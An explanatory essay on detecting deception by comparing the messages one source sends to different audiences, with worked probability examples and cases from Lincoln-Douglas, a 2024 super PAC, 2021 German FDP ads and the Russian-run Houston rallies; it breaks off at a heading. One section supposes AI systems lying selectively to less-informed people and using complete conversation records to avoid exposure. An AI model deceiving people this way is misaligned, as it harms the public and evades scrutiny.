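# Contradictory messages to different audiences as a way to detect deception

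## Why telling different groups different things can expose a deceiver

Someone who wants to deceive several groups often has a reason to tell each one a different story, but comparing the stories can expose the deception. If two versions cannot both be true, at least one is false, and a person can recognize this without knowing anything else about the subject. Lawyers use this method to challenge witnesses, and politicians use it to challenge their opponents.

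Suppose a company wants to build a plant beside a river with a town on each bank, and needs both towns to vote for it. In the east town, where many people are out of work, the company hands out leaflets promising 400 jobs. In the west town, where people worry about traffic and rents, it hands out leaflets promising a plant so automated that it will employ only 20 people. A woman in the east town cannot check the figure of 400, because the plant does not exist yet. But if she sees the west town's leaflet, she learns that the company has told at least one of the towns something false.

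An audience here is a group of people who receive the same version of a message, so the company has two. Tailoring means changing what one says or stresses to suit the audience. Campaigns now do this through microtargeting, which means sending advertisements to narrow groups picked out by personal data or location. In 2024, for example, one sender went as far as paying for advertisements with opposing messages about Kamala Harris.

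The kitchen-table discovery exposes the company only if four conditions hold. The messages must conflict. Someone must have both and put them side by side (comparison). That person must be able to establish that both came from the same source (attribution). Finally, deceit must explain the conflict better than a misprint or a change of plan, either of which would also produce two leaflets with different numbers. Attribution would fail if, for example, the west town's leaflet carried the name of a residents' association that the company secretly funds, because the cousins would then see two organisations disagreeing about a plant, which is not unusual.

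During the Illinois Senate race of 1858, the Democrat Stephen Douglas accused his Republican opponent, Abraham Lincoln, of telling different audiences different things. In his speech at Galesburg, *Lincoln-Douglas Debates Five (Galesburg); Douglas Opening Remarks*, Douglas read out passages from two of Lincoln's speeches. In Chicago in July, Lincoln had urged his listeners to drop all talk of one race being inferior to another. At Charleston in September, before a more southern crowd, he had said that he did not favour the social and political equality of the races, and that he wanted white people to have the superior position. Douglas could easily compare the speeches because he had both texts, and could attribute them even more easily because Lincoln had spoken in his own name. Douglas explained the contradiction by saying that Lincoln wanted votes at both ends of the state.

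Lincoln disputed both the alleged contradiction and the alleged motive. In his reply, *Fifth Debate with Stephen Douglas at Galesburg, Illinois, October 7, 1858*, he said he had consistently held that Black people had the rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, but that this did not imply social and political equality. He added that he had always known his speeches would be printed and read in both the North and the South, so he would have had little reason to tell each audience something different. His distinction accounts fairly well for what he had said about the Declaration of Independence, but less well for the passage about inferiority. Douglas had both texts, and no one doubted that Lincoln had spoken them, but reading them aloud could not settle whether he had contradicted himself or meant to deceive.

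### Contradictions, omissions and vague words

Most tailoring produces no contradiction. The company could have told the east town about the jobs and the west town about a bypass it would pay for, and both could be true. This is selective emphasis, which means telling each audience different things that can all be true together. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Online Political Microtargeting*, imagine a politician who shows Alice, who dislikes immigrants, an advertisement about curbing immigration, and the more progressive Bob one about fighting discrimination against immigrants at work. Jobless people read that monthly welfare payments will rise, while people who mainly want lower taxes read that nobody will draw welfare for more than a year. One government could do all of this, so the politician has tailored the messages, in the paper's words, "without technically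 lying".

Philosophers also distinguish lying from misleading. Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* gives the usual definition of a lie as an explicit assertion of something the speaker believes to be false, and a speaker can mislead people without one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a speaker believes there is a board meeting on Wednesday but says there is none on Thursday, hoping the listener will conclude that there is none all week. If the speaker tells a second colleague about Wednesday and the two colleagues then talk, they will find no contradiction. They may well work out that the speaker misled one of them, but they will have to argue about what the speaker should have mentioned, and their case will be much weaker than if they had two statements that could not both be true.

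Vague wording leaves even less to compare. If the company had promised both towns "a workforce that suits the area", the two leaflets would have been identical, and each town could have read its own hopes into the same sentence. A careful deceiver will prefer emphasis and vagueness wherever they are enough to mislead.

Some of the remaining contradictions arise because the liar forgot an earlier lie, and others because the liar's aim requires them. If the company's agent invents a Norwegian investor for one town and a Danish one for the other, the scheme didn't need the mismatch, and better notes would have prevented it. The job figures, however, have to conflict, because the east town will vote yes only if it expects hundreds of jobs and the west town only if it expects hardly any. Even a perfect memory can't remove that contradiction, so the company can only keep the leaflets apart or hide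 who printed them.

Deceivers probably need to contradict themselves less often than it seems, though, because they can sometimes persuade groups that want opposite things without making them believe contradictory claims. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025) models a challenger who knows what each voter wants and sends private messages to different groups. By revealing different information to different voters, the challenger can persuade people with diametrically opposed preferences and win an otherwise unwinnable election. The company might likewise tell the town on each side of the river a different attractive fact. That would stop working once both towns asked the same direct question, such as how many people the plant will employ, and insisted on a number.

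### How likely it is that the two halves meet

Each resident holds only half of the evidence, so exposure depends on contact between the towns. Call any two people who are in contact across the river a cross-group pair. Let m be the number of such pairs, and let p be the chance that a given pair compares leaflets and notices the conflict. If the pairs are independent of one another, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − p) multiplied by itself m times, and the chance of at least one comparison is

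1 − (1 − p)^m.

These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured them. If each of 1,000 pairs has a one-in-a-thousand chance (p = 0.001), the formula gives about 63%. At the same p, it gives about 10% for 100 pairs and more than 99% for 5,000. With enough pairs, the overall probability is high even if each pair is mostly indifferent.

Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses an expression of the same form for the chance, per unit of time, that at least one of N conspirators reveals a secret. He sets each person's weekly chance at about one in 13 million. At that rate, a secret kept by some 53,000 public health staff would have an even chance of coming out within 171 weeks. The parallel is imperfect because each of his conspirators knows the whole secret and can reveal it alone, whereas a resident with one leaflet has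 nothing to reveal. Grimes also assumes independence, which is the weak point when the same reasoning is applied to two audiences.

The assumption that each pair of people compares messages independently fails when groups rarely mix. Contact between such groups tends to run through a few shared workplaces or families, and if people there avoid the subject, hundreds of pairs stay silent together. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody discusses the subject and a 10% chance that people discuss it freely, in which case each pair has a 1% chance of comparing messages. The average chance per pair is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one comparison among 1,000 pairs drops from 63% to about 10%, because the many comparisons in the talkative case are mostly redundant and don't make up for the lack of any in the silent case.

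In 1858, Douglas claimed that Lincoln found it hard to manage a debate in the centre of Illinois, where people from the North and the South lived side by side. A sender can also try to keep audiences apart. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of coordinated groups of AI-controlled accounts that fit misleading information to each community's language and culture, and add that someone could design these separate pictures of reality to divide the communities.

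The formula also leaves out people who deliberately look for contradictions. Douglas compared the messages given in Chicago and Charleston himself, without waiting for voters from the two places to meet. For a rival or reporter with access to both messages, one pair is enough and p is close to 1, so access matters a great deal. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out that targeted advertisements can stay hidden from everyone outside the target group, so a rival may be unable to compare them with other messages.

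### How much a contradiction proves

Honest sources contradict themselves too. The innocent inconsistency rate is how often an honest source does so, through error, chance or a change of mind, and it largely decides what a contradiction is worth as evidence. Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should shift a probability, shows why. Let D be the probability of deceit before anyone has compared anything, c the chance that observers see a deceiver contradict itself, and h the innocent inconsistency rate. Once observers have seen a contradiction, the probability of deceit is

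D × c / (D × c + (1 − D) × h).

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sources, or 1%, are deceivers, and that observers see 60 of them contradict themselves. If 30% of the 9,900 honest sources also contradict themselves, that adds 2,970 innocent sources, and a source that contradicts itself has only a 2% chance of being a deceiver. If only 0.3% of honest sources do so, that adds about 30, and the chance is 67%. Catching every deceiver instead of 60% of them would raise the 2% only to about 3%, so an investigator gains far more from a low rate of contradiction among honest sources than from catching more deceivers.

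The rate depends heavily on what the investigator counts. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* distinguishes consistency within one statement, between repeated statements by one person, and between members of a group. Repeated statements by one person are the closest match to the leaflets, but honest people look inconsistent on this measure if every difference counts. Stanley and Benjamin (2016), in *That's not what you said the first time*, describe an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people watched a video of a mock crime and were then interviewed twice. In the second interview, 98% of them added at least two details. On average, they repeated 20.4 details, added 8.4 and dropped 9.2.

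Outright contradictions were much scarcer. According to *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, Gilbert and Fisher found few contradictory details, and only 49% of those were accurate, against 95% of the details that witnesses repeated consistently. So an investigator who counts only contradictions works with a far lower innocent rate. The price is that selective emphasis goes free, because honest forgetting leaves the same trace: different details on different occasions, all of which can be true. (A witness is recalling an event, of course. A campaign that reads from a script has less excuse.)

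Language models, the text-generating systems behind AI chatbots, also give inconsistent answers without any intent to deceive, at rates that vary with the test. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four sets of questions, rewording each question without changing its meaning. The models often switched between a right and a wrong answer, with mismatch rates that reached more than 23%. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) gave five models 270 prompts ten times each and checked whether a model's ten answers supported one another. Llama 4 was consistent on 97.4% of prompts and Qwen 3, the least consistent, on 89.6%. The failures included differences in how specific the answers were as well as real contradictions. Inconsistency rates like these are close to the bad case in the calculation, which is a problem for anyone who would judge a model deceptive from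 one pair of answers.

Comparing more statements makes an honest source more likely to look deceptive. If an honest source has a 0.3% chance of contradicting itself in any one pair of statements, then over 100 independent pairs the chance of at least one contradiction is about 26%. A patient opponent can find a contradiction in almost anyone's record if it is long enough. It helps to check whether the contradictions match what each audience wanted to hear. A deceiver's should do so repeatedly, while honest mistakes should show little such pattern. Douglas made this kind of accusation, although he had only a handful of passages to support it.

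Prior suspicion matters as well. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), how often any such test errs depends on its accuracy, the threshold for a positive result, and how common deception is among the people tested. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) reports that polygraphs perform well above chance in investigations of known events such as crimes, but are too inaccurate for screening employees to find spies. Contradictions should work similarly. If the prior probability of deceit is 20% instead of 1%, a contradiction raises that probability to 33% even if innocent companies contradict themselves 30% of the time, which is enough to justify questioning the company.

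### A deceiver with a complete record

In most of these cases, the liar is a person or an organisation that can remember only so much and hold only so many conversations. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues pointed out in *Truthful AI* (2021) that AI could let a small group hold millions of personalised conversations. Such a system could lie to the people who know least about a topic and tell the truth to those who know more, so the people best able to expose a falsehood would never hear it. Schroeder and colleagues describe AI agents that keep persistent identities and memories while varying what they say. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components of such swarms, including memory and the ability to stay in character, are already emerging, though nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

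Such a system could look up everything it had ever told anyone before it spoke, so it wouldn't contradict itself by forgetting. Could it then keep telling different groups whatever suited its purpose indefinitely without being caught?

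## Case reports: opposing political messages from one source

Campaigns run by people have already told different groups opposite things, and outsiders have caught some of them. Three of the better-documented cases come from the American presidential election of 2024, the German federal election of 2021 and a street protest in Houston in 2016. Journalists found the conflict in the two election cases by comparing the messages, but the link between the Houston messages was found another way.

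### Future Coalition PAC, 2024

In September 2024, a new super PAC called Future Coalition PAC ran conflicting ads in two swing states about Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The group presented Harris as a loyal friend of Israel in parts of Michigan with many Arab and Muslim residents, where many people were angry about American support for Israel's war in Gaza. In parts of Pennsylvania with many Jewish residents, its ads said she had let Israel down.

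The Hill's *Super PAC hits Harris with contradictory ads on Israel* (2024) quotes both scripts at length. The Michigan narrator said that Harris had "chosen a side, the right side", that she had put supporters of a free Palestine "in their place", and that viewers could trust her to always support Israel. The Pennsylvania narrator asked why she had supported denying Israel weapons it needed against Hamas and shown sympathy for antisemitic college protesters. The ads thus gave voters in the two states opposite accounts of how Harris had responded to the protesters.

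The PAC's narrator spoke as a supporter of Israel in both states, and only the verdict on Harris changed. HuffPost's *Elon Musk Helped Fund The Most Cynical Super PAC* (2024) describes the Michigan ads as a known trick, in which a campaign praises a politician for a quality it expects the audience to hate.

The scripts contradict each other, in the strict sense, less clearly than the headlines suggest. Harris backed President Biden's decision to withhold 2,000-pound bombs from Israel, and she planned to continue nearly all other American aid without new conditions. A campaign could build either advertisement through selective emphasis on parts of that record. But the PAC also gave opposing verdicts on her, presenting her in one script as a candidate whom friends of Israel can always trust and in the other as one who denied Israel the weapons it needed. Nobody could sincerely hold both opinions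 at once, so the PAC didn't mean at least one of them, even if each factual claim is defensible.

The PAC released the Pennsylvania advertisements on Wednesday, 18 September, and by Thursday a reporter was asking political strategists about the mismatch for Jewish Insider's *New Republican super PAC airing contradictory ads about Harris’ Israel record* (2024). The article cites Facebook's ad library, a public archive of advertisements, as its source for where the Pennsylvania videos were running. The PAC had put its own name on both sets of advertisements, so attributing them took no work.

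Later reporting made an innocent explanation even harder to believe. 404 Media's *This Is Exactly How an Elon Musk-Funded PAC Is Microtargeting* (2024) used targeting data published by Snapchat to show that the PAC had chosen its audiences by ZIP code (postal code). It sent one message to parts of Michigan with many Muslim voters and the other to parts of Pennsylvania with many Jewish voters. Poor communication between employees might lead a national group to run different advertisements in two states, but it is much less likely to lead the group to pick out Muslim and Jewish neighbourhoods and send each the message most likely to put it off Harris.

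Reporters therefore knew almost from the start that one group had paid for everything, but it took about four more weeks to learn where the money came from. In a filing that became public on 15 October, the PAC disclosed that its entire $3 million had come from a nonprofit called Building America's Future. The Hill dates the single donation to 16 August, before the advertisements began. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its own donors, though the Wall Street Journal had reported earlier in October that Elon Musk was one of them. HuffPost, drawing on New York Times reporting, says the nonprofit had raised about $100 million over four years from only a dozen or so donors. It is not public how much of the $3 million came from Musk. Attribution can evidently be partial, since a reader could learn in September that the two messages had one sender, and in October who had funded the sender, without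 ever learning who had approved the scripts.

The PAC continued its campaign after it was exposed. It had spent nearly $530,000 at the time of the first report. By the time of Jewish Insider's *Future Coalition PAC continues to air inflammatory ads targeting Harris’ Israel record*, which appeared before the donor filing, it had spent nearly $1.6 million and was airing a new set of opposing advertisements. One Michigan spot called Harris and her Jewish husband, Doug Emhoff, "America's pro-Israel power couple". Another said she had stood up to protesters against the war, while a new Pennsylvania spot accused her of sympathising with them.

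The PAC also changed its name on Facebook. Syracuse University's *Final 2024 Report* (2024), a study of election advertising on Facebook and Instagram, found that the original page had disappeared because either the group or Facebook had removed it. A page called FC PAC had opened on 29 September, about ten days after the first press report. The researchers linked the two pages through a shared administrator email address, website and telephone number. In late October, the new page ran another pair of opposing advertisements, which made virtually the same argument but switched the side that Harris supposedly favoured. The two pages ran 44 advertisements that mentioned a presidential candidate, which cost an estimated $338,578 and were shown about 20.8 million times. The PAC spent roughly another $137,000 on Google advertisements aimed at Michigan.

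It probably helped that the PAC had little reputation to lose. It had existed only since July, and its second Facebook page had eight followers and no posts. A committee set up for one election can close after the vote, whereas a company that wants to build a plant between two towns has to keep dealing with both.

The contradiction also did little to rebut the advertisements. If a voter in Dearborn, a Michigan city with a large Arab American population, had learned what the PAC was telling Jewish voters in Pennsylvania, she would have had good reason to distrust the PAC, but not to conclude that Harris opposed the war. Harris did support Israel, as the voter could confirm in any newspaper. Jim Zogby, founder of the Arab American Institute, told HuffPost that the campaign was devious and a kind of disinformation, and that the problem was that "Democrats don't have a response". Larry Ceisler,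 a Democratic operative in Pennsylvania, thought the advertisements would make little difference because the voters they were aimed at already knew where Harris stood.

Professional campaigners worried more that the advertisements would reach the wrong voters than that they would cause a scandal. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist in Michigan, told Jewish Insider that the pro-Israel message could backfire if it reached pro-Israel voters, and that he had seen the advertisements himself. Eric Levine, a Republican fundraiser, feared that praise for Harris would give hesitant Jewish voters "license to vote for her". This harm could occur without anyone comparing two messages, because a pro-Israel voter who sees only the Michigan advertisement may believe it and vote for Harris. A sender who praises a candidate to damage her therefore has a reason to keep audiences apart even if nobody notices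 the contradiction.

Harris's campaign had been running advertisements for Arab and Muslim voters in Michigan that featured her promise not to be silent about suffering in Gaza. The PAC based its Pennsylvania attack partly on these advertisements, asking Jewish voters why she was running them. Her promise was compatible with support for Israel, so the advertisements were a case of selective emphasis. The PAC took her message from one audience to another, much as Douglas had carried Lincoln's words across Illinois. A tailored message can lose its sender votes when it reaches the wrong audience, even if it doesn't contradict anything else the sender has said.

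### German party advertising in 2021

The German case began in April 2021, when the satirical television show ZDF Magazin Royale, presented by Jan Böhmermann, asked viewers to install a browser extension that logged the political advertisements Facebook showed them and how the advertisers had targeted them. More than 17,000 people took part, according to noyb (2021), a European privacy organisation that later used the records. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that 134,000 advertisements were shown to 17,451 users between April and September, and dates the first findings to 24 September, two days before the federal election.

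The pair that drew the most attention came from the Free Democratic Party (FDP), a pro-business liberal party, and concerned climate policy. Facebook users whom the platform had classed as interested in green issues saw the party promise to protect the climate through a state limit on CO2. Users classed as frequent travellers saw it reject "state measures, restrictions, or bans". *Personalisierte politische Online-Werbung* (Gilga, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) gives the same account, also naming the FDP, and cites the show's research. In its own statement, noyb refers to parties that sent groups of voters "opposing messages", but does not name the FDP in that connection. Both accounts that name the party rely on the same television investigation, so their agreement adds little independent support.

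Whether the FDP contradicted itself depends on the exact wording of the two advertisements and on whether either mentioned emissions trading, which the party campaigned for in 2021. Under that system, the state caps total emissions and companies buy and sell the right to emit within the cap. Someone who favours it can consistently support a strict limit on CO2 and oppose bans on flying or driving. On this reading, the party described one policy to two audiences and stressed the half that each would like. A literal reader would object that a limit imposed by the state is itself a state measure and a restriction, so a party cannot promise one and reject all state measures and restrictions. The second message was misleading on either reading, because a frequent traveller who saw only that message would have had little idea that the party wanted a cap.

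The number of FDP advertisements is a further complication. University of Mainz's *Weekly Analyse der Posts & Ads zur Bundestagswahl 21* (2021) found that the party ran 124 advertisements in 899 versions on Facebook and Instagram in the week from 30 August to 5 September, and that 93% cost no more than €99 over their whole run. A study for the media regulator Medienanstalt NRW likewise found that the FDP got more total impressions than either the AfD or the Greens by spending less on a larger number of advertisements.

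The 899 versions form about 400,000 possible pairs, so two could conflict by accident, although most versions probably differed only in a picture or a line of text. But environmentalists got the cap and travellers got the promise of no bans, and a careless party would have been as likely to send each group the other's message. This match between message and audience suggests deliberate tailoring, although it can't show that anyone at the FDP thought the two messages were incompatible.

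Voters would have struggled to make this comparison themselves. Even if an environmentalist and a frequent traveller lived in the same building, each would have had to remember a small advertisement, mention it, and recognise that the other's was different. The volunteers' browsers saved the advertisements automatically, and the journalists compared them. The targeting data also showed whom the party was trying to reach, which Facebook's own archive did not reveal in any detail at the time.

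The political consequences are hard to detect. Three polls taken between 22 and 24 September put the FDP at 11% or 12%, and it won 11.4% on 26 September. These figures rule out a collapse in support, but they are not evidence that voters heard about the advertisements and did not care, because the story had only two days to spread and many Germans had already voted by post.

The later legal complaints concerned how parties had chosen their audiences, rather than contradictions between their messages. In December 2021, noyb asked volunteers to donate their records, because it needed a "perfect case" that it could prove, and by then only about 4,000 people still had the extension. In March 2023, it filed complaints against six parties. The FDP was not one of them, although the Berlin data protection authority opened its own additional investigation into the party soon afterwards. noyb alleged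 that the six parties had used people's political opinions to select them for advertising, which it objected to because European data protection law gives such information special protection. It also warned that parties could gain an advantage by making contradictory promises, but it used this to explain why the law matters and did not allege it as an offence. A party that sent contradictory advertisements to two postal districts, without using anyone's political views, would fall outside the complaints.

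According to IAPP's *NOYB alleges German political parties 'microtargeted' voters on Facebook* (2023), the far-right AfD was the only party to answer questions from the news site Euractiv, and it said it had targeted users much as Facebook itself does. In February 2025, just before the next federal election and more than three years after the broadcast, noyb reported that the authorities had not decided any of the complaints.

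Sources differ on whether the affair changed how parties behave. Repp (2026), in *The Strategic Use of Microtargeting*, quotes an expert who says that almost all German parties declared before the 2025 election that they did not want to use microtargeting actively, and describes this as something like an informal consensus. noyb examined the advertisements and found that parties were still targeting people, sometimes indirectly, for example through an interest in bands popular on the political right. Both accounts can be true if parties dropped the most conspicuous methods and kept the others. Repp relies on three interviews, spending data and an analysis of posts, so his work is better evidence of what parties wanted people to think than of what they did. Even if parties did cut back, stricter European rules may have been a bigger reason than embarrassment over the FDP's advertisements.

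### Two rallies in Houston, 2016

On 21 May 2016, two groups of demonstrators faced each other outside an Islamic centre in Houston. A Facebook page named Heart of Texas had advertised a protest there against what it called the Islamification of Texas. Another page, United Muslims of America, had advertised a rally at the same place and time to defend Islamic knowledge. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg that operated many false social media accounts, ran both pages. Richard Burr, then the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described the case at a public hearing on 1 November 2017 and said that promoting the two events had cost about $200.

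This operation shows that contact between audiences is not enough to expose a common source. The audiences stood across a street from each other and could read each other's placards. Everyone there knew the messages conflicted, but they had no reason to suspect that one organisation had written both, because the agency had given each message its own apparent author, as with the river company's leaflet in the name of a residents' association.

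Data about the accounts revealed the link. In September 2017, Facebook announced that an internal investigation had found about 470 connected false accounts and pages, probably operated from Russia, which had bought some 3,000 advertisements for about $100,000. The Houston pair stood out once investigators could go through the pages' material. Nobody had used the conflicting calls to protest to trace the pages to St Petersburg. Facebook's announcement came nearly 16 months after the rallies, with the presidential election in between.

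Once account data had identified the common source, the conflict between the messages revealed a good deal about its motive. Heart of Texas on its own might have been the work of a Russian company that disliked Islam, and United Muslims of America the work of one that sympathised with Muslims. But an organisation that sincerely held either view would not have called both crowds to the same place at the same time.

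The assumption that a sender with two stories wants to keep its audiences apart fits the other two cases but not Houston, where the agency brought them together, apparently to set Americans against one another. A sender with this aim has nothing to fear from contact between the groups as long as nobody can trace the messages, and the contact may even make each group more certain that its enemies are real.

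Domestic groups can also conceal their connections by using separate names. Building America's Future, the nonprofit that funded Future Coalition PAC, also funded Progress 2028, an initiative that Syracuse University describes as apparently left-leaning and modelled on Project 2025, the conservative policy programme. Future Coalition PAC advertised to both its audiences under one name, and a reporter found out within about a day. But a reader who came across Progress 2028 would have had to trace its funding to learn that it came from the same donors.

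### The cases nobody has found

All three senders left evidence that investigators could use. Future Coalition PAC signed its advertisements, and the platforms published them. The FDP's advertisements reached members of an unusually large panel of volunteers. The Internet Research Agency left traces in accounts that Facebook searched only after the 2016 election had become a national scandal. A campaign that left no such evidence would not appear in a collection of known cases, so these cases don't show how often contradictory campaigns go undetected. Three known cases would imply about nine in all if investigators expose one in three, but about 300 if they expose one in a hundred.

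The times to exposure are misleading for the same reason. The delays of one or two days in 2024, at most five months in Germany and about 16 months for Houston come only from campaigns that somebody caught. A contradictory campaign from 2016 that is still secret would already have lasted ten years, but it would be missing from these figures.

Small campaigns are especially likely to be missing. Suppose that Facebook shows an advertisement to one user in 10,000. If a panel of 17,451 people resembles other users, the chance that at least one member sees it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^17,451, or about 83%. If the opposing advertisement reaches an equally large but separate audience, the chance that the panel sees both is about 68%. If each advertisement reaches only one user in 100,000, the chance is 16% for either one and less than 3% for both. These reach figures are invented, and the viewers of one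 satirical show are unlikely to resemble Facebook users in general, which would make some audiences even harder to observe. *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) covers more than 80,000 political advertisements from the same German election, with over 1.1 billion impressions. Many of the FDP's €99 advertisements must have reached very few people.

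Investigators also search where there are records. Syracuse University could follow advertisements across Facebook and Instagram because Meta, which owns both, gives approved researchers access to its data. The university notes that advertisements on TikTok, Google, YouTube and Snapchat could not be tracked in the same way. Even Meta's records were incomplete. According to PPC Land, the German volunteers had seen thousands of advertisements that were missing from Facebook's ad library, and the company replied that "no system is perfect". Letters, telephone calls and doorstep conversations leave even fewer records. Future Coalition PAC used post as well as video, and investigators cannot compare a leaflet with other messages if nobody keeps a copy.

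News value also affects which cases become known. A group that tells Muslims and Jews opposite things about Israel makes headlines, while a party that talks to pensioners about pensions and to students about rents does not, even if it has promised both groups the same money. Known cases will therefore lean towards direct contradictions on divisive subjects, and they probably make contradiction look like a more common form of message tailoring than it is.

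It is also unclear whether the recipients ever learned about the other version. Community leaders did. Halie Soifer of the Jewish Democratic Council of America condemned Future Coalition PAC's advertisements in October 2024, and Zogby commented on them in the same article. Jewish Insider had covered the story for a largely Jewish readership a month earlier. But there seems to be no survey of whether voters in Dearborn or the Philadelphia suburbs had heard what the PAC was saying in the other state, or whether German environmentalists had heard about the FDP's promises to travellers. Trump won both Michigan and Pennsylvania, but those results alone don't show whether the advertisements worked or whether their exposure hurt him.

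Research on targeted advertising gives some reason to doubt that voters would notice opposing messages on their own, or mind them much. Gilga and colleagues report that even labels more conspicuous and informative than those now used on social media do not necessarily make people more aware that a political advertisement is targeted. A person who doesn't realise that an advertisement is targeted at her has no reason to wonder what other audiences are seeing. Repp describes a 2025 eye-tracking study by Noetzel, Binder and Matthes in which people who judged a targeting strategy manipulative did not think worse of the party responsible if they already favoured it. The study tested targeting in general, and a flat contradiction might offend people more. Still, a party's own supporters may be the most willing to forgive a contradiction, and they are often the people the party most needs to turn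 out.

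## Field studies: how politicians tailor without contradicting themselves

Exposed campaigns such as Future Coalition PAC's are a poor guide to what politicians ordinarily do. Researchers can avoid this problem by first choosing politicians, whether or not they are under suspicion, and then comparing what each one tells people on opposite sides of an issue. Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015) did this with every US senator in *Explaining Explanations*.

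### Two letters to every senator

In 2007, the Senate debated a comprehensive immigration reform bill, which effectively died when its supporters lost a cloture vote to end debate. The researchers arranged for each of the 100 senators to receive letters from two constituents, one who supported the reform and one who opposed it. The supporting letters all had the same wording, and so did the opposing ones. Sending both letters to every senator let the researchers compare each senator's two replies. With only one letter per senator, they could have measured tailoring on average but could not have seen any particular senator doing it.

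Grose and colleagues found no sign that senators hid the vote by ignoring constituents who would dislike it. Senators were as likely to answer a constituent who disagreed with them as one who agreed, and as likely to tell either one how they had voted. "Maybe you'd expect them to hide their votes, but they don't," Malhotra told Chipman (2015), in *Neil Malhotra*, an article for Stanford's business school.

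Senators tailored the rest of the letter to the constituent's views. A senator who had voted for cloture would tell an opponent of immigration so, but would also be more likely to mention amendments that put more money into border security, or support for stricter enforcement at the border. A senator who had voted against cloture would tell a supporter of immigration so, and then describe efforts to reunite families or admit more skilled workers. The researchers call it compensating when a politician states an unwelcome position and adds more welcome ones. When the constituent agreed with the vote, senators could instead reinforce it with further examples on the same side.

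Most senators tailored their replies, although Chipman reports that some sent essentially the same letter to both constituents. Two replies from one office can also differ for reasons other than tailoring, such as two members of staff drafting them on different days. No senator received the same letter twice, so the study could not measure this variation. Measuring it is easier in later research that puts paired questions to AI assistants, because repeating a question takes almost no effort. But chance variation would not explain why the senators' replies consistently mentioned border-security amendments to the constituents who wanted more border security.

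The experiment examined individual letters, but it is probably some evidence about messages to groups too. Congressional offices answer much of their mail with prepared text, so other opponents of reform in the same state probably received similar letters.

### What readers remembered

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned ordinary people to read either a tailored or an untailored letter from the senators' real replies. They then asked whether people agreed with the senator on immigration, how favourably they viewed the senator, how likely they would be to vote for the senator, and how the senator had voted on the bill. Every senator had stated that vote in the letter.

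Readers were more likely to support a senator who tailored the letter than one who simply explained the vote. The gain was largest among readers who disagreed with the vote.

The recall results were more surprising. Nearly everyone who read an untailored letter could say how the senator had voted, but accuracy fell by nearly half among people who read a tailored one. Malhotra told Chipman that adding a few lines about border control or visas for skilled workers was enough to "get it down to a coin flip".

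People who had never seen the letter would also be expected to guess right about half the time, since a senator had voted either for or against the bill. The few added lines therefore seem to have cancelled, on average, everything that readers would have learned from a plain statement of the vote. The figure doesn't show how many readers came to believe the opposite of the truth. Half may have been sure of the wrong answer, or most may have been unsure and guessed. Chipman's article describes senators as convincing people that they had taken the opposite position, which fits the first possibility better.

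Each participant read only one kind of letter, so the experiment does not show how people would react to seeing both. A reader who liked the senator's remarks on border security might feel cheated on learning that a neighbour had received a paragraph about green cards instead. Or she might not mind, because she would see that both letters reported the same vote.

Real constituents may also read less carefully than people in a survey, or throw the letter away. Broockman and Butler came closer to ordinary conditions in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, in which sitting state legislators sent their constituents official letters with randomly assigned content. Voters did not think worse of a legislator for taking a position they had previously opposed, whether or not the letter justified it. If senators' constituents are equally forgiving, a senator might lose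 little by stating the vote and adding nothing else. But the two experiments don't test quite the same thing, because compensating means drawing attention to a different position that the reader already likes, rather than defending the one they oppose.

### Why these letters survive comparison

Imagine that a senator who voted for cloture writes to Ana, who supports immigration reform, and to Ben, who opposes it. She tells both of them how she voted. She also tells Ana about an amendment that would give more green cards to the parents of citizens, and Ben about one that would put more money into border security. She supported both amendments. Ana and Ben each conclude that the senator is on their side.

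If Ana and Ben compare the two letters, they will find no contradiction. The senator used selective emphasis, and the only fact in both letters is the same in each. Ben might complain that she didn't mention the green cards. She could reply that he had asked about enforcement, that the letter was only a page long, and that she had told him plainly about the vote. Ana's and Ben's beliefs about the senator conflict, but neither belief is stated in the letters.

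Worse still, comparing memories could lead them to take an honest statement for a lie. Suppose Ana remembers the vote correctly and Ben's memory is no better than a coin flip. In about half of such pairs, Ana would insist that the senator voted for the bill, Ben would insist that the senator voted against it, and they would reasonably conclude that the senator had told them opposite things. Investigators who rely on what people recall hearing, instead of on the texts, should therefore expect a higher innocent inconsistency rate.

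It is harder to say whether the senators were deceiving anyone. People who disagree often mention what they have in common out of politeness, and the experiments measured how the letters affected readers, not what the senators intended. Grose and colleagues find it troubling that readers are so easily misled about a vote, but they also point out that the senators did not hide their votes and engaged with constituents who disagreed.

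The senators probably looked more honest on their votes than they would have on some other subjects. Anyone can look up a Senate vote, so a senator who lied to a constituent about one would be taking a large risk. There is no such record for checking a promise about the future, such as the river company's job figures, or an assurance given in a private meeting. An experiment about a recorded vote is therefore weak evidence of what people do when nobody can check.

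Immigration also covers many issues, including border security, family reunification and visas for skilled workers, so a senator with a mixed record could find something true to say that would please almost anyone. On a single question, such as whether to close a particular hospital, a politician would have less to say to make up for an unwelcome position.

Politicians can also create this material in advance. Malhotra gave Chipman the example of senators who vote for a bill but also vote against ending a filibuster on it. Such a senator can later tell the bill's supporters about one vote and its opponents about the other. Both statements are true, and someone comparing them would need to know enough about Senate procedure to see which vote had mattered.

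### How often campaigns contradict themselves

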